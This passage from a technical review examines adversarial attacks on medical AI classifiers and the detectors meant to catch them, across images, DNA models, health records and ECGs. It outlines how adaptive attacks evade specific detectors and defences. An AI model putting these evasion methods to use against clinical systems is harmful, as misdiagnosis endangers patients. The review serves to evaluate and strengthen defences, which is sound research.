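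Carlini and Wagner had dealt with the weighting problem by merging the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". Its score is:

s_adv = (1 + g) × max(s₁, …, s_N)

where s₁ to s_N are the raw scores of the ordinary classes. If "healthy" scores 2 and "pneumonia" scores 5, a detector score of 0.4 gives the extra class a score of 7, and the merged classifier's answer is "adversarial". A detector score of −0.4 gives the extra class a score of 3, and the answer is "pneumonia". An ordinary attack that gets the answer "pneumonia" from the merged classifier has therefore met both goals.

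### Which detectors raised the attacker's cost

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Their attacks nearly always succeeded, so they compared detectors by how large the perturbation had to be, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table gives the average perturbation size with and without each detector.

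| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class added to the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detectors that relied on a second neural network were the least effective. An attacker can fool the second network in the same way as the first. The kernel density detector nearly doubled the perturbation an attacker needed on MNIST, to a size that people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against attackers who did not try to evade it, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

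Dropout was the hardest detector for the attacker to evade. On CIFAR-10 it made the perturbation about five times larger, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first attack, which used the extra class, failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The uncertainty score depends on the classifier's probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude and guide the search poorly.

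They then replaced the uncertainty score with a simpler stand-in. They fixed several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. Such an image should have low uncertainty, so the attack didn't need to compute the score. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

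Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detection methods they had not completely broken, and randomness the most promising direction for future work. Medical results offer little support for this. In Yao and colleagues' tests on retinal images, dropout uncertainty was no better at catching ordinary PGD attacks than flagging images at random.

Another of the ten detectors looked for unusual activity in directions along which normal images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because those directions corresponded mostly to the border pixels, which are almost always black in the originals and slightly grey after a standard attack. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the method found no difference between normal and adversarial images. Many CT and MRI scans also have a black background, so a medical detector could easily pick up the same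 artefact.

### Five medical defences attacked again

Levy and colleagues applied this approach to five medical-imaging defences published at established conferences. They re-implemented each one, confirmed that it performed about as well against the original attack as its designers had reported, and then designed their own attack with the same perturbation budget.

The first defence is Li and Zhu's Gaussian detector. The second, by Li, Pan and Zhu, fits a separate Gaussian to each class and adds adversarial training. The third averages the predictions of several networks, also trained partly on adversarial examples. The fourth builds a denoiser into the classifier. The fifth tries to make the network less sensitive to small changes by adding layers of radial basis functions, whose output depends on distance from a learned centre.

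The table shows the percentage of correct results for classification and the Dice score for segmentation, where the model outlines a tumour or lesion. The Dice score measures how well that outline overlaps the correct one (100 is a perfect match). OCT (optical coherence tomography) produces cross-sectional scans of the retina.

| Defence | Task | Clean images | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
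|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian detector | Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Class-wise Gaussian detector | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Class-wise Gaussian detector | Retinal OCT | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Radial-basis layers | Chest X-ray, any condition | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
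| Radial-basis layers | Brain MRI segmentation | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| Radial-basis layers | Skin-lesion segmentation | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

Switching from the original attack to the adaptive one cost the defended systems an average of 50 points on the six classification tests and 41 on the two segmentation tests. (Levy and colleagues give 30 for segmentation, which doesn't match their own table.)

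The Gaussian detector fell to a very simple stand-in. Its likelihood function made the search numerically unstable, so Levy and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary squared distance between an image's features and the average of the clean ones. A bound on the Mahalanobis distance explains why this can work:

D²(x) ≤ ‖z(x) − μ‖² / v

where v is the smallest variance of the clean features in any direction. An attack that brings the features close enough to the average must also bring the Mahalanobis distance down, whatever the covariance matrix. With 1,024 features, v could be tiny and the bound very loose, so the formula doesn't guarantee success, but in the experiment the detector's score fell from 90.4% to 4%.

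Levy and colleagues do not report a two-sided test, which might have caught some of these images for being too close to the average.

Adversarial training made the class-wise detector harder to evade. The attack first looked for the wrong class that was easiest to reach, then altered the image so that both the classifier and the detector would classify it as a member of that class. It still succeeded against the combined system on about 81% of X-rays and 86% of OCT scans.

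Levy and colleagues defeated the ensemble by computing a one-step FGSM perturbation for each network separately and averaging the results. If the networks had relied on different patterns, the perturbations would largely have cancelled out. For example, if five of ten perturbations brightened a pixel and five darkened it, the average change would be zero. The ensemble's accuracy fell to zero, so the perturbations evidently matched on most of the changes that mattered.

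The added radial-basis layers are part of the classifier, so there is no separate detector to evade and the result does not really test a joint objective. Levy and colleagues used more and smaller steps, ran several kinds of attack and kept the best result for each image. Much of the fall therefore reflects the weakness of the original attack, which left the undefended chest X-ray classifier right 62.3% of the time. Standard attacks in most other studies have left such classifiers with almost no correct answers.

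### How far the medical results can be trusted

The original and adaptive columns differ so much that small re-implementation errors would not change the conclusion. But Levy and colleagues tested two of the defences on networks that the designers had not used. They replaced the ensemble's networks with ResNet20 because the originals performed poorly on the available CT images, and they used ResNet34 for the radial-basis layers because they could not obtain the designers' code. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the two ideas but weaker evidence about the published systems.

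The rows also measure different things, so the last column cannot be used to rank the defences or to conclude, for instance, that radial-basis layers are safer than an ensemble. The Gaussian detector's 95.2% on clean images is almost exactly the share of them that its threshold should accept, so that row probably measures detection rather than diagnosis. The class-wise rows combine detector and classifier errors in one number.

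A few numbers look odd. The segmentation model with radial-basis layers scored higher on attacked skin images (83.3) than on clean ones (77.6), which suggests that the original attack did not work properly on that model. On chest X-rays, the classifier did worse under the original attack with the same kind of layer than with no defence. In the published version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2024) call their work a qualitative study. That is fair, because it establishes that informed attackers can defeat these designs but not exactly how often they would.

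For all the defences except the denoiser, the attacker appears to have had full knowledge of the classifier and the defence. This is the right assumption for a security test, but a real attacker may know less.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

The denoiser learns during training to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, and the classifier uses the resulting internal representation. The denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers who did not know the model's parameters, so Levy and colleagues tested an attack without using the parameters. The attacker knew the design and the training data, trained a few copies with the same defence, and built adversarial X-rays that fooled the copies. These X-rays cut the real model's accuracy from 85.5% to 3%.

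This attacker still knew a good deal. Levy and colleagues also chose the most effective adversarial examples before trying them on the real model. Their description could mean that they chose the best version of each X-ray, which would make the 3% a fair result, or that they dropped the X-rays that were hard to attack, which would exaggerate the attacker's success.

It is less clear whether an attack carries over to a model that the attacker has not copied so closely. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe transfer attacks as often weak and estimate that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random values.

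In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a large study, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates for medical images. They built attacks on one network and tried them on others in the same family, using four convolutional networks and three vision transformers with tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. The average success rate was 72% to 82% between convolutional networks, depending on the pair, and 91% to 93% between transformers. The lowest average was 52.8%, for convolutional networks on CheXpert chest X-rays, where a patient can have several conditions at once.

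These rates probably overstate how often the attacks succeed. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet photographs and did not train them further on medical images. They also defined success as the share of images that the network classifies wrongly after the attack, which would include images it had already got wrong. Random guessing among nine tissue types would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

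The effect of the budget, the largest allowed change to a pixel, supports this suspicion. Raising it 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, increased transfer success between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. A real attack should gain much more from an increase that large.

They found that attacks built on several networks at once transferred 92.3% of the time, compared with about 81% for attacks built on one, which is consistent with Levy's attack on the denoiser. The comparison is more informative than either rate alone, because any images the networks already misclassified would count equally toward both.

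Curl and colleagues did not test detectors or transfer between the two families. A detector gives the attacker a second model to guess at, and the evidence on how much this helps the defender is mixed. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attack still beat the detector with the extra class 98% of the time, with a perturbation 4% larger than a transfer attack needed with no detector. But Yao and colleagues' hidden attacks, built on a substitute model, often failed to get past the detectors on chest X-rays when the network was a ResNet-50. Secrecy may help in some cases, but a hospital could not know in advance whether it would help with its own system.

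A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that such attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%, because they would fail that often even against an undefended model.

### What a credible test needs

A poor adaptive attack is not enough to test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with some kind of adaptive attack. They bypassed every one using only well-known techniques.

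The attack has to target the detector itself. One of the thirteen is the noise-based detector that *Are Odds Really Odd?* also defeated. Its designers had tested it against a standard attack averaged over random noise, and it still caught most of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that the signs of an attack depended on its type. PGD made the classifier abnormally confident, while CW produced images so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changed the classifier's answer. Averaging removed the sensitivity to noise but not the excess confidence.

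They therefore changed the attack's goal from producing the wrong label to matching the class scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of these images, and none when the attack also averaged over noise.

The attack's objective must also match exactly what the attacker needs. Another of the thirteen defenses has a separate detector for each class and runs only the predicted class's detector. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to satisfy the detectors for every wrong class at once, which used up budget on detectors that the defense would never run on that image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

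A researcher must then confirm that the attack has converged, meaning that more effort would not improve it. For the defence just described, doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, adds several simple checks:

- An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one.
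- A larger budget should always raise the success rate, which should eventually reach 100%.
- An adaptive attack should do better than any attack that ignores the defence.

If a check fails, the most likely explanation is a fault in the attack. Curl and colleagues' success rates are nearly flat, which is a warning sign under the second check.

Finally, evaluations should fix the false-positive rate, since a detector can catch every attack by rejecting every image. Bryniarski and colleagues report the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector when it flags 5% of normal images. By this measure, if 90 of 100 altered scans get the wrong label and the detector flags 20 of those 90, the attacker's success rate is 70%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%.

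Researchers still use the checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it and uses AutoAttack, whose automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks meet several of the checklist's requirements. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that researchers can't apply AutoAttack directly to many defences that detect and reject inputs. They have to design an attack by hand for each of these detectors.

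### How many medical papers meet the standard

I compared four medical detection papers from 2023 to 2026: Mohandas and Manwani (2023), Joel and colleagues (2023), *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (2024), and Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026). None lists an attack aimed at its own detector among those it tested, so none meets the first requirement. Levy and colleagues found the same in the papers behind all five of their defences, bringing the count to zero out of nine. The sample is small and not systematic, so it can't give a rate for the whole field.

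The MRI paper comes closest to testing its detector against an attacker who knows about it. The detector uses the frequencies in a brain scan instead of the pixels, and four of the paper's seven attacks also alter frequencies. But these attacks are designed to fool only the classifier.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe their method as a defence against white-box attacks, but their attacker has white-box access only to the classifier. A proper test of their noise detector would use an attack like the one by Tramèr and colleagues, which made adversarial images match ordinary ones in confidence and stability.

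Testing against adaptive attacks became routine in general machine learning several years earlier. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of new defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The computing required can't explain why medical imaging has been slower. Bryniarski and colleagues published their code, and on a single graphics processor their attacks took a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet.

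## Detection for genomic data, health records and heart signals

The adaptive attacks on medical detectors described so far all targeted images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Attackers have different options with other biomedical data. A letter in a DNA sequence cannot be changed slightly, a health record mixes numbers with codes, and a jagged perturbation stands out on the smooth curve of a heart tracing.

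### When a small change alters the right answer

Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters (A, C, G or T), so an attacker can only replace whole letters. The perturbation budget can therefore limit how many letters change, rather than how far each value moves.

A sequence of 300 letters has only 900 one-letter variants, because each position has three alternatives. A developer could run the classifier on all of them, which would be impossible for an X-ray. But changing two letters gives about 404,000 variants.

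The results of such a check would be hard to interpret, because a changed answer is a mistake only if the original label is still right. In sickle-cell disease, a single A replaced by a T in a haemoglobin gene makes a healthy sequence harmful, so a classifier should change its answer.

The closest thing to an invisible change in DNA is replacing one sequence with another that codes for the same protein. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can code for the same building block of a protein. For example, CTG and CTC both code for leucine. But even these swaps sometimes affect how the cell processes a gene, and most human DNA doesn't code for protein, so it has no such equivalents.

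Rarity is also weak evidence of tampering. Any healthy person's genome differs from the reference genome at millions of sites. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of these differences would raise 400 false alarms for a patient with four million of them. Diagnostic laboratories are also often looking for rare variants.

### Gene expression

Gene-expression data record the activity of each gene as a number, so an attacker can make small changes, and nobody can judge by eye whether thousands of these numbers look normal. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) attacked classifiers for two tasks. The first was telling cancerous from normal samples in a set of 18,673, built around The Cancer Genome Atlas. The second was recognising COVID-19 in 50,000 records taken from only 26 people in an atlas of lung cells. They tested five classifiers on each task: a random forest, XGBoost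 (another method that combines decision trees), two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

The attack finds the genes that most influence the classifier's output and moves their values towards those of a real sample that the classifier gets wrong. The altered sample should then look like one that the classifier would naturally misclassify. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's parameters but does need similar data. The attack requires many changes, since the damage rose steeply only after it had altered about 400 genes. For comparison, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also gave random values to randomly chosen genes.

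To test whether the attacks could be detected, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi joined all the samples in a dataset into one long signal and computed its frequency spectrum. They compared the spectra before and after each attack with a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The targeted attack scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on the cancer data and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the COVID-19 data, depending on the classifier. The random changes never scored above 0.05. From these scores, they conclude that the targeted attack closely mimics the original data, while the method easily detects random changes.

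The contrast is real, but it is weak evidence of how well detection would work in a clinic. The method compares a whole dataset with its unaltered original, and a hospital that receives one patient's sample has no original to compare it with. The paper reports no threshold, true-positive rate or false-positive rate, and gives no figure for how similar two genuine datasets would be.

The spectrum also seems to be a coarse measure. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi ran Auto-PGD, a stronger version of PGD, letting each value change by up to a quarter of its full range. The attack cut the accuracy of the three neural networks on the cancer data to between 0.1% and 12.1%, yet the similarity stayed between 0.96 and 0.99, higher than for their own attack. A detector that examined each sample's features might have caught either attack.

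Some subsets did look different after the targeted attack. Among the COVID-19 random forest's false negatives, the similarity was only 0.095. But a defender would need the correct diagnoses to pick out the false negatives.

### DNA language models

Genomic foundation models are large neural networks trained on DNA from many species and then adapted to particular tasks. *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them: DNABERT-2, two versions of Nucleotide Transformer, HyenaDNA and GenomeOcean. The 26 test datasets contained sequences of 70 to 1,000 letters. A typical task was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene.

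The four attacks were PGD, FIMBA, BertAttack and TextFooler. The last two come from language processing and replace the pieces of a sequence that most affect the model's output. Luo and colleagues measure success as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over the five models, BertAttack scored 99.0%, TextFooler 94.7%, PGD 39.1% and FIMBA 37.1%. Luo and colleagues attribute FIMBA's weak result to limits in its released code and its original test set-up. FIMBA was also designed for numerical gene-expression values rather than letters.

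The scores near 100% probably overstate the models' errors. Luo and colleagues found that the attacks often changed biologically significant regions, which they take as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But a promoter that has lost an essential part may no longer work as a promoter, and the benchmark counts every changed answer as a failure, including any that became correct when the sequence changed. Pal and colleagues' altered X-rays raised the same problem, but a clinician could reread those images, while the equivalent check for DNA is a laboratory experiment.

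Luo and colleagues tested three defences, all borrowed from work on language and images because they knew of none designed for genomic foundation models. The first is adversarial training on TextFooler examples. The second, FreeLB, is a form of adversarial training that builds on PGD and needs less computation. The third, ADFAR, adds signals from anomaly detection to adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that a model kept under attack, averaged here over the five models.

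| Defence | BertAttack | TextFooler | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5.3 | 60.9 |
| Adversarial training | 1.2 | 37.1 | 75.6 |
| FreeLB | 2.0 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| ADFAR | 7.3 | 49.8 | 69.9 |

No defence did much against BertAttack. Adversarial training helped HyenaDNA most. The model kept 84.2% of its accuracy against TextFooler, the attack it had trained on, but only 0.8% against BertAttack. Both attacks replace pieces of the sequence, so a defence trained on one attack can evidently fail against a similar one.

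Luo and colleagues also assembled a training set called GenoAdv from several attacks and report a 34.71% improvement over training on TextFooler examples alone. That figure appears to average relative gains, and most of it comes from BertAttack, where retained accuracy rose from 1.2% to 2.5%. The averages against TextFooler and PGD barely changed.

Storing a model's numbers at lower precision had a larger effect. With 8-bit numbers, TextFooler's success against DNABERT-2 fell from 92.4% to 19.9%, and BertAttack's from 96.2% to 59.5%. But the change gave one of the Nucleotide Transformers almost no protection from BertAttack, which still succeeded 99.4% of the time. Luo and colleagues suggest that rounding the numbers creates flat regions where small changes to the input have no effect. Flat regions can also stall an attacker's search without making the model safer, as happened with rounded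 pixels. Building an attack on the full-precision model and trying it on the rounded one would help to separate the two explanations.

None of these tests includes a stand-alone detector. ADFAR comes closest, but the benchmark reports only its classification accuracy, not how many altered sequences it recognised or how many normal ones it would have flagged.

### Scoring and repairing a sequence

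A DNA language model learns to predict letters from the letters around them, which suggests an outlier test. The detector adds up how surprising each letter is:

S(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | surrounding letters), summed over the n letters

An altered sequence should contain letters to which the model assigns low probability, and so get a high score. Researchers usually report exp(S), the perplexity, which is 4 for a model that assigns equal probability to all four letters at every position. Luo and colleagues describe perplexity detectors for ordinary text, along with purifiers that mask suspicious words and use a language model to replace them. They did not test either on DNA, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they work on it.

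Suppose an attacker changes one letter in a 300-letter sequence, replacing a letter that had a probability of 0.6 with one that has a probability of 0.05. The total surprise rises by log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, but the average per letter rises by only 0.008 (ignoring any effect on the neighbouring letters). Normal variation between genuine sequences could easily hide a difference that small.

A detector could instead score a sequence by its single most surprising letter, but harmful mutations are often surprising too. Luo and colleagues list predicting the effects of genetic variants among the uses of these models, and these predictions often use the same likelihoods. A high score could therefore mean that somebody tampered with the sequence or that the patient has the disease.

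In ordinary text, BertAttack uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context. If the DNA version does this well, a similar model will assign its changes high probability. BertAttack, which did the most damage, could then pass a likelihood test without any adaptation.

Like purification, repair can erase genuine signs of disease, but the problem is more severe. A model asked to fill in the altered letter of a sickle-cell gene would probably restore the common letter, and the repaired sequence would test as healthy. A useful trial would have to report how many genuine disease variants the repair removed, as well as how many attacks it undid.

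### Health records and feature attributions

For health records, researchers have tried a detector that uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to every possible combination of the others.

In a made-up example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 10% with no information, 30% with a blood test alone, 20% with a drug record alone and 60% with both. The blood test adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The drug record adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%. With thousands of inputs the exact calculation is impractical, so researchers use approximations.

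An attack has to change inputs that influence the prediction, which may leave an unusual pattern of SHAP values. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) applied this idea to natural images, using SHAP values for units inside the classifier. Watson and Al Moubayed applied it to health records and chest X-rays in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*.

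Their first record classifier used intensive-care data to predict deaths, and their second used 62 measurements per patient to predict hypertension. The attack, called LAVA, makes few changes and avoids those that an expert would easily notice. It cut accuracy from 81% to 43% for deaths and from 73% to 44% for hypertension. They used PGD and CW to attack an X-ray classifier for enlarged hearts.

Watson and Al Moubayed built two kinds of detector. The supervised detectors were trained on the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked inputs. The others used autoencoders trained only on the SHAP values of genuine inputs, and classified each input by its reconstruction error. The table gives the percentage of inputs each detector labelled correctly. The X-ray columns show the lower of two results, one for each order of the attacks.

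| Detector | Deaths | Hypertension | X-ray, attack seen in training | X-ray, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, supervised network | 77 | 81 | 99 | 46 |
| SHAP, autoencoder | 65 | 53 | 79 | 77 |
| SHAP, variational autoencoder | 66 | 53 | 85 | 86 |
| Kernel density | 67 | 67 | 83 | 66 |

The title calls the method attack-agnostic, and the autoencoders' results on X-rays support this for two attacks, although they still needed some labelled attacks to train a support vector machine to separate normal from suspicious errors. On health records they did worse than kernel density, and 53% is close to guessing if half the inputs were genuine. Only the supervised detector did reasonably well on records, and it was trained and tested on the same attack. When the same design was tested on an unfamiliar attack on X-rays, it fell to between 46% and 58%, so it is the detector least likely to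 recognise a new attack.

Watson and Al Moubayed think LAVA is harder to detect because it selects changes by their influence on the model, which disturbs the SHAP values less. An attacker could directly try to keep the SHAP values as close as possible to the originals, but Watson and Al Moubayed leave that attack to future work. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that nearly imperceptible changes to an input can significantly alter a model's explanation, which suggests that the SHAP values can also be manipulated.

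The autoencoder detectors' mistakes were also more common for people with enlarged hearts, who accounted for 29% of the X-ray dataset but 40% of the images the detectors got wrong.

### Monitoring data

Vital signs and glucose readings raise the problem of rarity again, since sick people produce unusual numbers. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, measured this with a standard outlier score:

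M = 0.6745 (x − median) / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median. A reading counts as an outlier if M is above 3.5 or below −3.5. If the median glucose level is 140 and the MAD is 20, a reading of 250 has an M of 3.7 and counts as an outlier, although a person with diabetes may well reach that level after a meal.

In a set of intensive-care records used to predict sepsis, outliers made up an average of 4.8% of a patient's genuine readings, but 37.2% for one patient. In a set of 12 people with type 1 diabetes, the average was 11.9% and the highest was 19.3%. A detector trained on all patients' data may accept such a wide range of values that attacks fall within it.

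Elnawawy and colleagues therefore train the detector on fewer patients. They simulate an attack on every patient, measure how far it moves the model's prediction over time, and keep only the less affected group. They add adversarial versions of those patients' data so that the detector doesn't learn too narrow a definition of normal. Across predictions of glucose, mortality and sepsis, this raised the true-positive rate by an average of 16.2% when the attacker did not know the classifier's parameters and by 3.9% when the attacker did. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, stayed about the same for most detectors but fell for one that compares each input with its nearest neighbours.

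The simulated attacker has some medical knowledge and can, for example, keep a false heart rate consistent with the patient's blood pressure. But the attacker does not know that a detector exists and does not try to lower the detector's score, so the gains apply only to standard attacks.

### Heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. Attacks designed for images also work on ECGs, but they leave visible traces. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that was 88% accurate at classifying single-lead recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise. They found that PGD added square steps that no heart would produce.

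Their own attack searches only for smooth perturbations, by averaging the change at each moment with the changes just before and after it. This averaging nearly cancels a perturbation that jumps between +10 and −10 at every step, but keeps one that stays at +10 for a while. The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly.

Two specialists then compared original recordings with altered versions. On average, they judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs showed the same class of rhythm, so the alterations had rarely changed the correct label. The DNA benchmark lacks this check. The specialists also tried to identify the altered recording in 100 pairs for each attack. They succeeded 95% of the time with PGD and 62% with the smooth attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

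*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar experiment in which three cardiologists gave altered recordings the same labels as the originals. They noticed some of the perturbations but thought the recording equipment might have caused them. A person reading an ECG may therefore notice a change without suspecting an attack.

A simple detector that looks for abrupt steps would probably catch PGD on an ECG and miss the smooth attack. Han and colleagues did not test a detector, but they added random noise to their perturbations and smoothed them again, and the new versions still fooled the network for 87.6% of the attacked recordings. This is evidence against the assumption that adversarial examples are fragile. It doesn't prove that a noise-based detector like Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's would fail, because smoothing makes the noise gentler than the noise their detector uses.

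Most ECG defences change the classifier instead of flagging inputs. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) describes a classifier trained partly to identify perturbations, and reports that it resisted six attacks better than other recent models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* and *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* also rely on network design. These studies don't establish how often a separate detector would catch a smooth attack.

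Attacking a real ECG sensor is harder than editing a file. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a device that injected adversarial signals into the sensor's readings and changed the diagnosis in three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes. The success rate was low, but a monitor that analyses every heartbeat gives an attacker many attempts.

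### How much adaptive testing each field has had

Medical imaging is well ahead of these fields in testing detectors, mainly because Levy and colleagues and Yao and colleagues built attacks to evade them. For health records and monitoring data, Watson and Al Moubayed postponed this kind of test, and Elnawawy and colleagues excluded such attacks from their threat model. In genomics, FIMBA's targeted attack passed a spectral comparison it was not designed to evade, and GenoArmory's attacks are aimed at the classifier rather than a detector. The ECG studies have no stand-alone detector to attack.

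Glucose readings, vital signs and ECGs are ordinary numbers, so an attacker could use much the same combined objective as against an image detector, with added limits to keep the signal plausible. DNA needs a different search because its letters can't change gradually. This may slow an attacker down but offers little protection, because an informed attacker needs only one variant that fools the classifier and evades the detector. Suppose ten of the 900 one-letter variants of a sequence fool the classifier without changing the biology, and the detector catches each with 90% probability. If the detector's misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

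## Detectors designed for informed attackers, and the theoretical limit

A developer can prepare a detector for informed attackers by training it on attacks aimed at the detector itself and generating new attacks each time the detector improves. Adversarial training prepares a classifier in the same way.

*Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) presents such a defence for retinal images and chest X-rays. The same group had designed the hierarchical feature constraint, the attack that got past six medical detectors by keeping an image's features normal. The defence has two parts: Cushion, which compresses each image before classification, and Shield, which uses the classifier's features to accept or reject the result.

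### Why Shield uses the early layers

Yao and colleagues repeated their group's stress test on retinal images, this time with JPEG compression. The table shows how much an attacker who accounted for the compression and had a budget of 4/256 could raise the average feature value in each layer of a ResNet-50.

| Layer | No compression | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7% | +0.3% | −0.5% |
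| 4 | +32% | +14% | +5% |
| 10 | +73% | +26% | +6% |
| 15 | +210% | +92% | +30% |
| Second-to-last | +481% | +199% | +54% |

The first layers compute each feature from a small patch of pixels, so a change of four grey levels can't alter the feature much. Later layers amplify the change. An attacker can therefore make the deep features look like those of another diagnosis, but can do much less to correct the traces left in the early ones.

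Shield consists of a separate small neural network for each class. Each network reads features from four layers of the classifier, from early to late, and outputs a score S that is high for genuine images of its class. Training has two sides:

1. The attacker takes an image from another class and uses PGD to raise S as far as possible.
2. The developer adjusts Shield to maximise log σ(S(x)) + log(1 − σ(S(x̂))), where x is a genuine image of the class, x̂ is the attacked image and σ turns a score into a probability.

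The first term rewards Shield for accepting the genuine image, and the second rewards it for rejecting the attacked one. The budget grows from 1/256 to 16/256 during training. The training attacks only have to raise Shield's score, while a real attacker must also change the diagnosis, so the attacks should be harder in training than in use.

The early layers mattered most. When Shield used only the third activation layer of a VGG16 network, the complete defence had an AUC of 99.9% against an attacker who knew everything about it. The AUC was 97.8% with only the sixth layer, 36.2% with only the ninth, and 41.9% with only the twelfth.

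Cushion is ordinary JPEG compression at quality 80. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, compression did little to restore the right diagnosis on attacked X-rays. Here it only has to reduce the attacker's control over the features, which is easier. It also helped older detectors a little. Against PGD with the feature constraint, it raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 5.2% to 82.0%, but the detector still caught only 24.7% of the attacks at a 10% false-positive rate.

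### How well Medical Aegis held up

Yao and colleagues tested the defence against 100-step attacks with a large perturbation budget of 16/256. The fully informed attacker knew all the parameters and combined Shield's score with the CW objective. Against this attacker, Shield alone had an AUC of 90.2% to 92.7%, depending on the network and image type. Adding Cushion raised the AUC to between 98.7% and 100%. The complete defence had an AUC of at least 99.9% against attacks using the group's own feature constraint.

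No other medical detector reviewed here has a reported result close to this one against an informed attacker, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

The results against the informed attacker are AUCs, without a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, Shield would catch only about a third of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate where its AUC is lowest, around 90%. The complete defence, with an AUC of 98.7%, would catch about 79% at the same false-positive rate.

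The attack may also have been too weak. It added its two goals with fixed weights, which Bryniarski and colleagues showed can waste much of the budget. JPEG compression involves rounding, so the attacker had to use BPDA, the approximation that nearly doubled DiffPure's apparent robust accuracy. This approximation could also explain some of the improvement that came with Cushion. The paper reports no test with a larger budget, which would help show whether the attack was working.

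(The printed formula for the attack has a sign that would make Shield more suspicious of the image. This is probably a misprint, because the attack lowered Shield's AUC further than any other adaptive attack did.)

One attack designed without taking the detector into account was more effective than the informed attacks. It was a version of CW that limits the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, and it reduced the complete defence's AUC on retinal images to 92.3% for ResNet-50 and 93.6% for VGG16. Without Cushion, Shield's AUC was higher, at 97.7% and 97.0%. Yao and colleagues suspect that Shield had overfitted to the adaptive attacks used in its training.

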